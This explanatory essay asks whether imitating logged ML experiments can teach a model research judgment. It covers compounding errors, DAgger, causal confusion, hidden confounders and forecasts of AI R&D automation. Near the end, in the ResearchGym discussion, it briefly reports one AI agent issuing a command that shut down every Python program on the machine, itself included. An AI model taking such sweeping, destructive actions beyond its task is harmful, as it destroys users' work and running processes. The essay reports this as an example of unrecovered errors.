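# Can research judgment be learned by imitating logged experiments?

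## What would it mean to clone a researcher's choices from experiment logs?

Behavior cloning trains a model to act by having it predict the actions of a demonstrator, the person or program it is meant to copy. The training data pair each situation the demonstrator faced with the action the demonstrator took, and the trained model is called a clone. Engineers applied the method to driving as early as 1988. Foster, Block and Misra point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that its most common form uses the same training objective as today's language models. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text that a person wrote.

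Machine learning researchers leave records of their work, such as code changes, settings, loss curves and sometimes notes. In chronological order, these records form a research log. One could train a model on such logs to predict a researcher's next decision. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, using decisions they extracted from the code histories of published projects. Logs are appealing as training data because a paper mostly describes a project's final results, while a log also shows the decisions made along the way, including those that led nowhere. It is unclear whether a model trained on these decisions learns the judgment that lets some researchers choose good experiments, or only the order in which researchers usually do things.

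### A small project and its log

Suppose a researcher is training a small language model. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, falls for a day as it should, then jumps. Such loss spikes are common, and she has three sensible responses. She can lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. This takes little effort and often works, but she learns little about the cause. She can spend an afternoon inspecting the data the model was training on when the loss jumped. Or she can drop the run, which loses the computing time already spent on it but frees the machine for something better.

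Her log for the week has five entries.

| Entry | Situation and action in the log | Result in the log | Missing from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts a baseline run with a learning rate of 0.0006 | Loss falls to 3.4 by step 8,000 | Why she chose this rate and this dataset |
| 2 | Loss jumps to 5.1 near step 9,000. She returns to the copy of the model saved at step 8,000 and restarts with a learning rate of 0.0003 | The run passes step 9,000 without a spike | The two options she passed over, and what they would have led to |
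| 3 | Lets the run finish | Final loss of 3.1 | Whether the lower rate cured the spike, or the restart did, since restarting also reshuffled the data |
| 4 | Repeats the run without warm-up (the gradual rise of the learning rate at the start) | Final loss of 3.3 | Why she tested warm-up and nothing else |
| 5 | Adopts 0.0003 as the default for a larger model | None yet | Whether the default suits the larger model |

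This log is tidy by the standards of real projects. It records all the settings and numbers, but it doesn't record her reasons or show whether she spent an afternoon reading the data.

### The cloning objective

We can treat the log as a training problem by defining a few terms. The situation at decision t, written hₜ, is everything the model sees at that point. At entry 2, this is the settings of the baseline run and the loss curve up to the jump. The action aₜ is what the researcher then did. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The researcher has a policy in the sense that she would lower the learning rate at some spikes and not at others, and the clone's policy is meant to match hers. The outcome is what the project achieved, such as the loss of the finished model or a finding that held up when others checked it. The horizon,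 T, is the number of successive decisions in a project, which is five here.

Behavior cloning looks for the policy that makes the following sum as large as possible:

Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ), added up over every decision t = 1, …, T in every logged project

The term π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the clone gives to the recorded action in the recorded situation. A clone that gave probability 1 to every recorded choice would get the highest possible score, 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of any smaller probability is negative. If the clone gives a probability of 0.6 to lowering the learning rate at entry 2, that entry adds −0.51 to the sum, compared with −2.30 for a probability of 0.1.

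The sum rewards a match with the recorded choice, whether or not that choice was good. Earlier results can enter through hₜ, but only as part of the clone's input. Suppose a large log held 100 spikes that all looked alike, and the researchers lowered the learning rate at 60 of them, inspected the data at 30 and dropped the run at 10. Suppose also that corrupted data caused every spike, so inspecting the data would always have been the best choice. The highest-scoring clone still assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three actions, for a total of −89.8. A policy that puts 0.8 on inspecting the data and splits the rest evenly would make the best choice far more often, but it scores −167.9.

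Foster and colleagues show that maximising this sum amounts to estimating the probability of each possible course of events when the demonstrator chooses the actions, so it is a faithful way to learn what the demonstrator would do. Whether one should want that depends on the demonstrator. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents cloning as assuming that the expert acts optimally, so that the recorded action is also the correct one. Foster and colleagues allow the demonstrator to be any policy, and they judge the clone by how far its average outcome falls short of the demonstrator's. The second reading is surely safer for research logs, because researchers halve learning rates out of habit or because results are due the next day, and a perfect clone would do the same.

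Two related methods use outcomes or goals, whereas cloning uses only choices. In reinforcement learning, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, a model learns the policy that collects the most total reward, so someone has to score the results of its actions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, as cloning does, but tries to recover the reward the demonstrator was pursuing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a researcher who lowered the learning rate at entry 2 could have wanted the lowest possible loss or just any finished model by the weekend.

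How much the clone can learn also depends on what its builders put into hₜ. They might include the whole loss curve, or only a line that mentions a spike. Gong and colleagues gave their model an instruction and the list of earlier decisions, but not their results. Leaving out the results in the loss-spike project would remove the table's third column, including the spike that prompted the second decision.

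### What counts as research judgment

Researchers usually call this kind of judgment "taste". *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in language models, follows the researchers Chris Olah and Neel Nanda in defining it as "the set of intuitions and good judgment" that guides a researcher's decisions throughout a project. For Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, picking a problem is only the most visible use of taste. Researchers also use it to decide which odd result deserves a week of work, whether an experiment will settle anything, and when to give up on a line of attack. On his account, taste combines gut feeling with explicit knowledge of the field, which a researcher can reason from and use to overrule the gut feeling. He thinks taste is mostly learned, and learned slowly, because a researcher makes few big choices and waits a long time to find out how they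 went.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research taste, divides taste into three abilities: picking problems worth solving, designing experiments, and interpreting the results. The loss-spike project calls for all three. The researcher has to decide whether the spike is worth understanding or is just a nuisance to get past. If it is worth understanding, a good next experiment would rerun the old learning rate on the reshuffled data, to tell whether the new learning rate or the reshuffling fixed the spike. The researcher also has to recognize that the success of the restarted run does not support the conclusion in entry 5 that the learning rate was to blame.

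The benchmark provides the problem and tests the second and third abilities, scoring them by results. By Jaffe and Sherburn's definition, a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing time has twice the expert's experimental taste. The model under test only proposes experiments and reads the reports, while a second, fixed model writes and runs all the code to keep programming skill out of the measurement. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has already exceeded their human baseline, so the main open question is whether logged choices can be used to improve a model's taste.

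From here on, research judgment means skill at choosing problems and experiments and at drawing the right conclusions from results. The evidence for it is better outcomes. Resembling respected researchers is not enough, because a model could copy every preference of a famous laboratory and still have poor judgment if the laboratory owed its success to its budget.

Workflow, by contrast, is the usual order of steps in a project. Researchers run a baseline before an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to find out what it contributed. They change the settings before they rewrite the method, and they write up at the end. Entries 1 to 5 follow this order, and so would the log of a much better or much worse researcher. A beginner who doesn't know the order wastes months, but knowing that an ablation comes next doesn't tell anyone which component to remove. At entry 4 the researcher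 tested warm-up, and we can't tell from the usual order of steps whether that was a shrewd choice or simply the easiest thing to test.

### Why forecasters care

People who forecast AI progress care about this because many of them expect taste to be the harder half of AI research to automate. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, separate experiment implementation from experiment selection. They expect implementation to be automated first, since code is plentiful and a test suite can check it, while nobody has a quick test for whether a piece of research advanced the field. They guess that AI systems as good as the best human coders, and much faster and cheaper, would speed up progress in AI software about fivefold, and that systems which also matched the best researchers would speed it up 25-fold, though they warn that these figures rest heavily on intuition. In AXRP's *50*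 (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Lifland explained the gap by saying that limited computing power for experiments constrains what coding labour can add, while five times better taste, as he defines it, gets five times more value from the same computing power. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) instead treats taste and engineering as one skill, so it does not predict how fast progress would go once AI systems do the research. Taste is hard to train separately because feedback is slow. Even on TasteVal, whose tasks Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made easy to verify, a single attempt can use 40 hours on a high-end processor, and in ordinary research it may take months or years to learn whether a problem was a good choice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training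 methods could produce the ability to choose which problems to work on. Logs of past decisions already exist, so if training on them were enough to teach judgment, it would avoid the slowest and most expensive step, running new experiments.

### Two hypotheses

The hopeful hypothesis is that cloning transfers judgment. A good researcher's choices depend on what she noticed in the results, so a model that predicts those choices well over thousands of projects has to detect the same things. People can learn in a similar way. Nanda advises beginners to guess what their mentor will say before asking, and he compares the mentor's answers to labelled training data, which beginners can learn from much faster than from their own failed projects. But he also advises them to find out why the mentor disagreed when a guess is wrong, and the cloning objective supplies only the researcher's choice, without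 the reason for it.

The deflationary hypothesis is that cloning transfers workflow and little else. If 90 of every 100 logged decisions are the step that anyone would take next, a clone that has learned only the usual steps will match about 90 of them and look impressive. Strong and mediocre researchers differ in the other ten. Those ten may also depend on information missing from the log, in which case no amount of training on the log would teach the clone to predict them. Even a clone that did reproduce them might only have learned somebody's preferences. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an investor's newsletter, says that decision records can teach a model a laboratory's taste but cannot establish that the taste was good.

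A clone that has learned judgment and one that has learned only workflow would make the same routine decisions, so telling them apart requires cases where the usual step is wrong. One such case is a new loss spike that recurs every time training reaches the same file, whatever the learning rate. A clone with judgment should read the file, while one with only workflow will lower the learning rate again, because researchers in the log mostly did that when they saw a spike.

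The answer may depend on the kind of decision. A large collection of logs may contain hundreds of loss spikes, varied enough for a model to learn when the usual response fails. Researchers choose a problem much less often, once or twice per project, and many logs begin after they have chosen. The log of the loss-spike project, for example, starts with a baseline run and doesn't include the decision to train a small language model.

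## Do a clone's small mistakes grow over a long project?

A clone learns only from situations that researchers encountered. Once it makes a choice that none of them would have made, its next situation may be unlike any in the logs, and a second bad choice becomes more likely. Engineers have seen this in cloned driving systems. The car drifts a little towards the edge of the road, where the human driver never went, so it has no example of how to steer back. A research project can involve dozens of decisions, so even a very accurate clone could go badly wrong before the end. How badly it goes wrong depends on how easily the project recovers from an error and on whether the clone could ever have matched the researcher.

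### How one error spoils later decisions

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss from compounding errors can grow with the square of the number of decisions in a project. Suppose each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 means the decision was completely wasted. Let ε be the clone's error rate, the share of decisions on which it departs from the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator reached. Testing the clone on logs held back from training gives an estimate of ε.

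The error rate may differ from one decision to the next, so write εₜ for the rate at decision t. The T rates add up to Tε. Until its first error, the clone has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it faces the same situations, and the chance that its first error falls on decision t is at most εₜ. After that error the logs tell us nothing about how well the clone will do. In the worst case it wastes decision t and every later one. That makes T − t + 1 decisions, which is never more than T. Multiplying each chance by T and adding up gives the bound:

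extra loss ≤ Σ εₜ × T = T × Tε = T²ε

One factor of T counts the opportunities to make a first error, and the other counts the decisions that a first error can spoil.

In a project of 50 decisions (T = 50), a clone that errs on 1% of them (ε = 0.01) loses 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 decisions on average if it recovers from every error immediately. If it never recovers, decision t is lost whenever an error has occurred by then, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summed over all 50 decisions, the expected loss is about 10.9. This second clone gets through about 60% of projects without any error and loses about 28 decisions on average in the others.

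| Decisions in the project | Expected loss if the clone recovers at once | Expected loss if it never recovers | Ceiling, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 | 100 |

Compounding hardly matters over the five decisions of the loss-spike project. Going from 50 to 100 decisions doubles the loss of the clone that recovers from its mistakes and more than triples the loss of the one that doesn't.

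A clone can reach the ceiling of 25 if all its errors fall on the first decision. Suppose it gets the first decision wrong in half of its projects and makes no other errors. Its average error rate over 50 decisions is still 0.01, but half of its projects fail from the start, so its expected loss is 25. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example with the same arithmetic. This is a concern for research because the early decisions include the choice of problem. A clone that chose the wrong problem half the time but made every later decision correctly could match 99% of the logged decisions and still waste half its projects.

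The bound also counts every departure from the demonstrator as potentially disastrous, which is too pessimistic for research. There are often several good next experiments, and a clone loses nothing by picking a different good one. So a clone that matches researchers on only 90% of decisions won't necessarily waste 41 of 50, the figure the never-recovers calculation gives for ε = 0.1. That calculation applies to errors that matter, and a held-out log doesn't show which errors those are.

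### Recovering from errors

Most real projects fall between instant recovery from a mistake and no recovery at all. Ross and colleagues describe this with a number u, the most that one wrong decision can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over right after it. When u is small compared with the length of the project, researchers call the task recoverable.

Some research mistakes are much easier to recover from than others. If the clone sets the learning rate too high, a researcher who took over would see the loss jump, go back to the saved copy of the model and restart, so the error spoils only a decision or two. If the clone lets test questions leak into the training data, the researcher might not notice, and every later result would be worthless. Using the whole computing budget on the wrong run is just as bad, because the researcher can't get the budget back even after noticing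 the mistake.

Ross and colleagues prove that the clone's extra loss over T decisions is at most uTε. Here ε is the clone's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one error can add to the loss if the demonstrator makes every later decision. The bound follows from considering a project in which the clone makes the first few decisions and the demonstrator makes the rest. Moving the handover one decision later changes only decision t, which the clone gets wrong with probability εₜ, so the move adds at most uεₜ to the expected loss. After T such moves the clone is running the whole project, and the additions total at most uTε. With 50 decisions and a 1% error rate, the limit is 2.5 decisions for u = 5 and 25 for u = 50.

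Recoverability alone isn't enough to keep a clone's mistakes from growing, though, because ε is now the clone's error rate in the situations it gets itself into. A clone might err on 1% of decisions in the researchers' situations and on 40% in its own. A researcher would know how to recover from the clone's situations, but if she never got into them, her log contains no examples of recovering.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers first train a clone in the ordinary way, then let it run tasks itself while the expert states what she would have done in each situation it reaches. They add her answers to the original data, train a new clone on everything collected so far, and repeat the cycle. In the early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions herself so that a poor clone doesn't end up in situations a better one would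 never reach. The developers finally keep whichever clone did best in validation. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods.

This is practical for games, since a round takes minutes and a planning program can act as the expert, as it did for Super Mario. In research, somebody has to run full projects directed by a clone that is still bad at directing them. A researcher then has to understand each situation well enough to say what she would do next. If a laboratory ran 20 rounds of ten projects with 50 decisions each, there would be 10,000 decisions to label. At 15 minutes per decision, that would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. There is also no theoretical guarantee that 20 rounds would be enough. With unlimited data in each round, the number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows roughly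 in proportion to uT, which is 250 for u = 5 and T = 50, before constant and logarithmic factors.

Old logs can supply only the first round. Every later round needs an expert who is available to answer questions.

### When a longer project does no extra harm

The quadratic bound gave researchers a reason to prefer methods like DAgger to plain cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that plain cloning can do much better than the bound suggests if it uses the logarithmic objective from the previous section and some other conditions hold.

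Foster and colleagues directly limit the chance of any error in a whole project, instead of the chance of an error at each decision. In the worked example, ε stayed at 0.01 however long the project was, so the chance of at least one error rose from 5% over five decisions to 39% over 50 and 63% over 100. The logarithmic objective adds up the clone's score over every decision in a project, so a candidate policy that departs slightly from the demonstrator at each of 100 steps gets a visibly worse total than one that departs at five. Longer projects therefore provide more evidence against a wrong candidate during training. The chance of any error in a whole project then shrinks as the number of logged projects grows, and longer projects do not raise it.

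The other half of the argument is about drift. The clone and the demonstrator face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whichever of them runs the project. An upper limit on that chance for the demonstrator's projects therefore also holds for the clone's. If a disagreement can lower a project's payoff by at most its full range, R, the clone's expected shortfall is at most R times the chance of a disagreement.

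For a demonstrator who always makes the same choice in the same situation, Foster and colleagues arrive at this guarantee, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of logged projects and |Π| is the number of candidate policies the training can choose from. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and a payoff between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is about 140/n, so 1,400 logged projects would keep the shortfall below 0.1. The formula doesn't include the horizon T, so this holds whether each project took five decisions or 500. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so the 1,400 figure shouldn't be taken literally.

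Language models already train on the logarithmic objective, so research can meet that condition. The bounded payoff is also reasonable if we judge a project by its final result, such as whether the finding held up, because the payoff can then range from 0 to 1 however long the project is. If every decision instead earns its own payoff, R grows with T, and the upper bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than to its square.

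A third condition is that the clone uses much the same rule throughout the project. A language model reuses the same parameters at every step, but the rule may have to become more complicated as projects get longer. Foster and colleagues found that the clone's shortfall stayed flat as the horizon grew in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, but rose with length in a task where the model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They attribute the rise to the more complex network needed to represent the expert on longer strings. Research is probably closer to the bracket task than to walking. The steps of a walk are much alike, but a late decision in a project may depend on a failed run from weeks before, and a rule for handling loss spikes doesn't help in choosing the next problem.

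The guarantee is weaker when demonstrators don't always make the same choice in the same situation, like the researchers who lowered the learning rate at 60 of 100 identical spikes. Halving the shortfall can then take four times as many logs instead of twice as many. The guarantee still need not weaken as projects get longer if the total payoff is bounded, but logged research projects are scarce enough that needing four times as many matters.

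Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no method that questions the expert during training can beat plain cloning on every problem, but they construct one where questioning helps enormously. The expert's first move is complicated and hard to predict, while the second move, which fixes a bad first one, is simple. Cloning needs many examples to learn the complicated move, whereas DAgger can get it wrong and learn the fix. Parts of research are similar. A researcher's initial learning rate is hard to predict, but it is much easier to learn that a diverging run needs a lower one.

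The remaining condition is that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, so that training could in principle find it with enough data. This condition is the most likely to fail in research.

### When no candidate matches the researcher

A clone of a researcher will usually fail that condition, if only because the researcher made her choices knowing things that the log doesn't contain. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that when the condition fails, cloning may not find the best of the imperfect candidates or even one close to it. The gap between the clone it finds and the best candidate can grow in proportion to the horizon.

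Here is a made-up example of how this happens. Suppose training can produce only one of two candidates, neither of which copies the researcher perfectly. Candidate A gives her choice a probability of almost 1 at every decision in 99% of projects. In the other 1%, which are of an unusual kind, A gives each of her choices a probability of only 0.01. Candidate B gives her choice a probability of 0.96 at every decision in every project.

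Over projects of 50 decisions, A averages −2.30 on the cloning objective, because the rare projects where it departs from the researcher carry an enormous penalty. B scores higher, at −2.04, so cloning selects B. But B follows the researcher at every decision in only 13% of projects (0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13), while A does so in 99%. With five decisions per project, cloning would still select B, but B would follow the researcher throughout 82% of projects. Selecting B does more harm as projects get longer, and collecting more logs doesn't help, because the averages converge to the same values.

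Changing the loss function doesn't remove the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each decision can face a gap proportional to the horizon. Their proof covers some methods that question the expert during training. However, it relies on a special construction in which the best candidate differs from the expert by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. They leave open whether a more natural case would be as bad.

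The logs contain enough information to avoid the gap. Rohatgi and colleagues show that one could do so by comparing the candidates in pairs over whole projects, using a score that limits how much a single project can count. In the example above, this would stop the rare projects from ruling out candidate A. But the method has to find the candidate that holds up best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for anything as large as a language model. They also show that, if a standard assumption from cryptography holds, no fast algorithm can do very much better than a gap proportional to the horizon, even for a much simpler family of models.

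A clone's small mistakes don't always compound, but when they do, more logs won't fix the problem. For research, I expect the pessimistic results to be the better guide, because the optimistic result depends on the condition that logs are least able to meet.

### Language models on long tasks

Language models add a complication because their earlier outputs become part of their later inputs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no judgment. They gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

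The models' accuracy per step fell as the task went on. If it had stayed constant, high accuracy would have let them complete many more steps. A model that gets each step right with constant probability p, and never corrects itself, has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so small gains in accuracy per step would make much longer tasks possible.

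To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' chat histories to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate after a long history without errors, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce the likeliest continuation of a text. Many mistakes in a text are good evidence that its author will make more, so a model that predicts the text well should predict more mistakes.

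Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, didn't show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on held steady at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern, or earlier turns may influence them less because the chat history leaves out the working. Removing the history also helped models without reasoning, which fits the second explanation.

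This matters for research clones because cloning trains a model to continue a record in the most likely way. A reasoning model fine-tuned on research actions alone might lose some of its protection, although these experiments don't test that. Keeping a running total is also very different from research, where mistakes are harder to spot and the model can't just discard its earlier results.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, tried two ways to make cloned language agents more robust without asking an expert for more labels. In both, the agent proposes several other actions for each situation in the expert's record, carries them out and records what happens. An agent learning to book flights, for example, might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The first method trains the model to predict what each action will lead to, then clones the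 expert as usual. The second has the model explain why the expert's action was better and trains it on that explanation. Both methods beat plain cloning across eight environments, including web navigation and tool use, and matched or exceeded it with half the expert data or less.

In the loss-spike project, this method would go back to the jump near step 9,000 and try the options the researcher passed over. It uses machine time where DAgger uses the expert's time, which is worthwhile on a website that responds in a second. For research, trying three alternatives at each of 50 decisions would mean 150 extra experiments per project. The alternatives are also only one step away from the expert's path, so the agent learns about its first mistake but less about where it would be after ten.

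The closest evidence on long research projects comes from *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026). The researchers took five award-level machine learning papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked AI agents to beat the existing methods. The agents ran on general-purpose models that were not trained to imitate research logs, so we can't use the results to measure how much cloning errors compound. The results do show what unrecovered errors look like in research.

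An agent running on GPT-5 beat the strongest existing method in only one of 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the paper's own solution. On average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Its progress mostly stopped after about nine hours, and giving the best runs another 12 hours didn't improve them. When Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea of the missing method, it still fell short of the existing methods, which suggests that carrying out the research held it back more than choosing what to try. Newer models have passed the human baseline on TasteVal, so these success rates are probably out of date, but the kinds of failure are still instructive.

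In one run, an agent using Claude Code started a training job that crashed, and the job's log file stopped updating at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13 the agent checked the file six times and found the same timestamp and file size each time. It noted that the timestamp was stuck, but put this down to delayed writing and kept waiting. By Ross and colleagues' measure this was a minor error, because a researcher who took over would have restarted the job within minutes. It became serious because the agent didn't recognise that the job needed restarting.

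Research logs might help with failures like this one. Unlike a recording of a good driver, a complete log includes many crashed jobs, bad settings and abandoned runs, along with what the researcher did about them. Entry 2 of the loss-spike project records a recovery that a clone could learn from. A log that kept only the successful runs would leave out these examples. But even a complete log covers only the kinds of trouble that people get into. Another ResearchGym agent, trying to clear out some duplicate processes, issued a command to shut down every Python program on the machine, including itself. A researcher's log is unlikely to show what to do after that.

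## What does a log leave out about why a choice was made?

A log may show that a researcher dropped a run without showing why. A clone trained on that log can then go wrong in two ways. Sometimes the information behind the choice is in the log, but the clone responds to something that merely accompanied the choice. Researchers call this causal confusion, and better training can correct it. At other times the researcher acted on information that never reached the log, such as a colleague's warning about the data, and better training can't recover it.

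### Responding to the wrong cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which two systems are trained to imitate recordings of a human driver. One gets a camera picture of the road and the dashboard, and the other gets the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both learn to predict the driver's actions in the recordings, but only the system with the covered dashboard drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the system that can see it learns to brake whenever the light is on. That rule works in the recordings because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. On the road, the light comes on only after the system brakes, so a system following this rule never starts braking.

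The same thing could happen in the loss-spike project. Suppose the researcher always creates a folder called "low-lr" just before she restarts a run with a lower learning rate. A clone could predict the restart from the folder and ignore the loss curve. It would score very well on held-out logs, which contain the same folders. But when the clone runs its own project, nobody creates the folder, so it lets the diverging run continue.

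Giving a clone more information can make it worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the clone's input. The clones with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never caught up. In Pong, where the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen, the clone that saw the number predicted held-out actions better but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a driving system that Wang and colleagues trained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Showing the system the car's recent path improved its predictions of held-out actions but roughly doubled its collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Testing a research clone on held-out logs would miss this problem, since the misleading cues are just as reliable there as in the training logs.

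To find the real cause, someone has to break the link between the cue and the choice, for instance by switching on the brake light and watching whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off. Each subset is a hypothesis about what the expert was responding to, so ten inputs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses. They let the network act using different subsets and compare the total rewards, or ask the expert what she would do in situations where the subsets lead to the most disagreement. They score each input separately so they don't have to try every combination. In the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. Asking the expert worked less well, and it didn't help in the Atari games.

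Tens of trial projects would be expensive for a laboratory, but asking a researcher about the same loss curve with and without the folder would take only a few minutes. The method also needs inputs that correspond to separate facts, which is easier with a table of settings than with an image. Because it only selects among the inputs it is given, it can't identify a cause that is missing from all of them.

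### Repeating the last action

The previous action is a common false cue, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting failure the copycat problem. A driver waiting at a red light brakes at every moment until the light turns green, and then accelerates. A clone that always repeats the driver's last action predicts every moment correctly except the change, but if it were driving, it would never set off. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the clone can work out the previous action from its input.

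They looked for it in six simulated robot tasks by training a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the network predicted the clone's actions more accurately than the expert's, with a squared error about eight times smaller for a hopping robot and nearly 40 times smaller for a humanoid. The clones whose actions were most predictable also tended to perform worst, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move.

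How much this affects research depends on how finely the log divides time. Suppose a log has an entry for every hour of a 48-hour training run, with "let it run" 47 times and "stop" at the end. A clone that repeats the last action gets 46 of the final 47 entries right but never stops a run. In the loss-spike project, the five decisions are all different, so repeating the last one never works. Merging many small code changes into one decision, as Gong and colleagues do, should therefore help. But if a researcher runs ten ablations in a row, a clone can still copy the pattern without understanding it.

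Wen and colleagues' remedy requires only the recorded demonstrations. A second network learns to predict the previous action from the clone's internal features, while the clone learns features that make this difficult. The second network also receives the correct next action, so training doesn't push the clone to discard information that the two actions share. The method improved performance across their tasks. To reduce causal confusion, *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses a record of where people looked. The equivalent in research would be a record of which plots and files the researcher opened before deciding.

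Pretraining hasn't removed the problem in robotics. According to *What Matters, When?* (2026), pretrained models that turn images and instructions into robot actions are still sensitive to irrelevant objects in view.

### A data bug the clone cannot see

Hidden information is a harder problem, because the clone can pick the best cue available and still choose badly. Suppose a log covers 100 training runs, each on a different dataset, and 20 of the datasets have a bug that scrambles part of the text. A colleague told the researcher which ones, and she drops only those 20 runs. Loss spikes appear in 18 of the 20 bad runs and, for harmless reasons, in 22 of the 80 good ones. The log records the spikes and her decisions, but not the conversation with her colleague.

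The clone sees 40 runs with spikes, of which she dropped 18, so it learns to drop 45% of spiking runs. It also sees 60 runs without spikes, of which she dropped two, so it learns to drop about 3% of those. If it then faces the same 100 runs, it does the following on average:

| Type of run | Number of runs | Researcher drops | Clone drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug and spike | 18 | 18 | 8.1 |
| Bug, no spike | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
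| No bug, but a spike | 22 | 0 | 9.9 |
| No bug, no spike | 58 | 0 | 1.9 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 20 |

The clone drops as many runs as the researcher does, but about 12 of the 20 it drops are good, and it keeps about 12 of the 20 bad ones. Always taking the likelier action wouldn't help, because the clone would then never drop a run. It would agree with her on 80 of 100 runs and catch no bugs. A million more runs of the same kind would only bring its estimate closer to 45%.

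The clone would behave the same way in a laboratory with clean data. There, 22 of every 80 runs would still spike, and the clone would drop about 15 good runs in every 100, while the researcher would drop none.

### When hidden information is harmless

A log can leave out some of what a researcher knows and still be enough to imitate from. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out which omissions matter. Their example is a set of drone videos of highway traffic, which show each car's position and speed but not the tail lights that drivers were responding to. In a simplified version there are two possible actions, and the right one depends on both the position and the light. The drivers always choose correctly and score 1. The light is on half the time at every position, so the videos show drivers taking each action half the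 time. A clone that reproduces those frequencies perfectly scores 0.5, because it can't see the light and so chooses the wrong action half the time.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim prove that plain cloning matches the expert's performance if the clone sees everything she based her choice on and no hidden factor influenced that choice. They also give an exact condition for when the clone sees less. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, but without the arrows that lead out of the expert's choice, X, so that X no longer affects anything. Imitation is possible if and only if the clone can see some set of facts, Z, such that X and the outcome, Y, are independent in this diagram once Z is known. This means that, for someone who knows Z, the expert's choice must not help predict the outcome except through its own effect on it.

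The data bug fails this test because the researcher's decision to drop a run is evidence that the data are bad, and the run would have turned out badly whatever she did. If she instead starts with a learning rate of 0.0006 because her previous laboratory did, that habit passes the test. The log may not contain the reason, but her choice is not evidence of anything else about the project's prospects. A clone that picks 0.0006 as often as she does will get the same results on average.

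The condition assumes that one knows the causal diagram but none of the probabilities. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim show that the recorded frequencies sometimes make imitation possible when the diagram alone doesn't. They define success as matching the expert's performance, so a clone that succeeds could still copy a bad habit from the expert.

### Facts that come to light later

A project may also reveal hidden information as it goes on. Suppose the researcher trains several models on each dataset, so a bug in the data affects all of them. If the runs spike independently, the chance of a bug is 45% after one spiking run, 73% after two and 90% after three. An observer who starts out knowing less than the researcher could know nearly as much by the third run.

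Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied hidden facts that stay fixed throughout a task. They prove that a learner can eventually match the expert's average performance if later observations reveal the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. This guarantee covers methods that let the learner act during training, such as DAgger, but not plain cloning. It depends on the error that remains after a long time, while the bound for plain cloning adds up all the errors from the beginning. On some problems, the early errors keep a clone from matching the expert.

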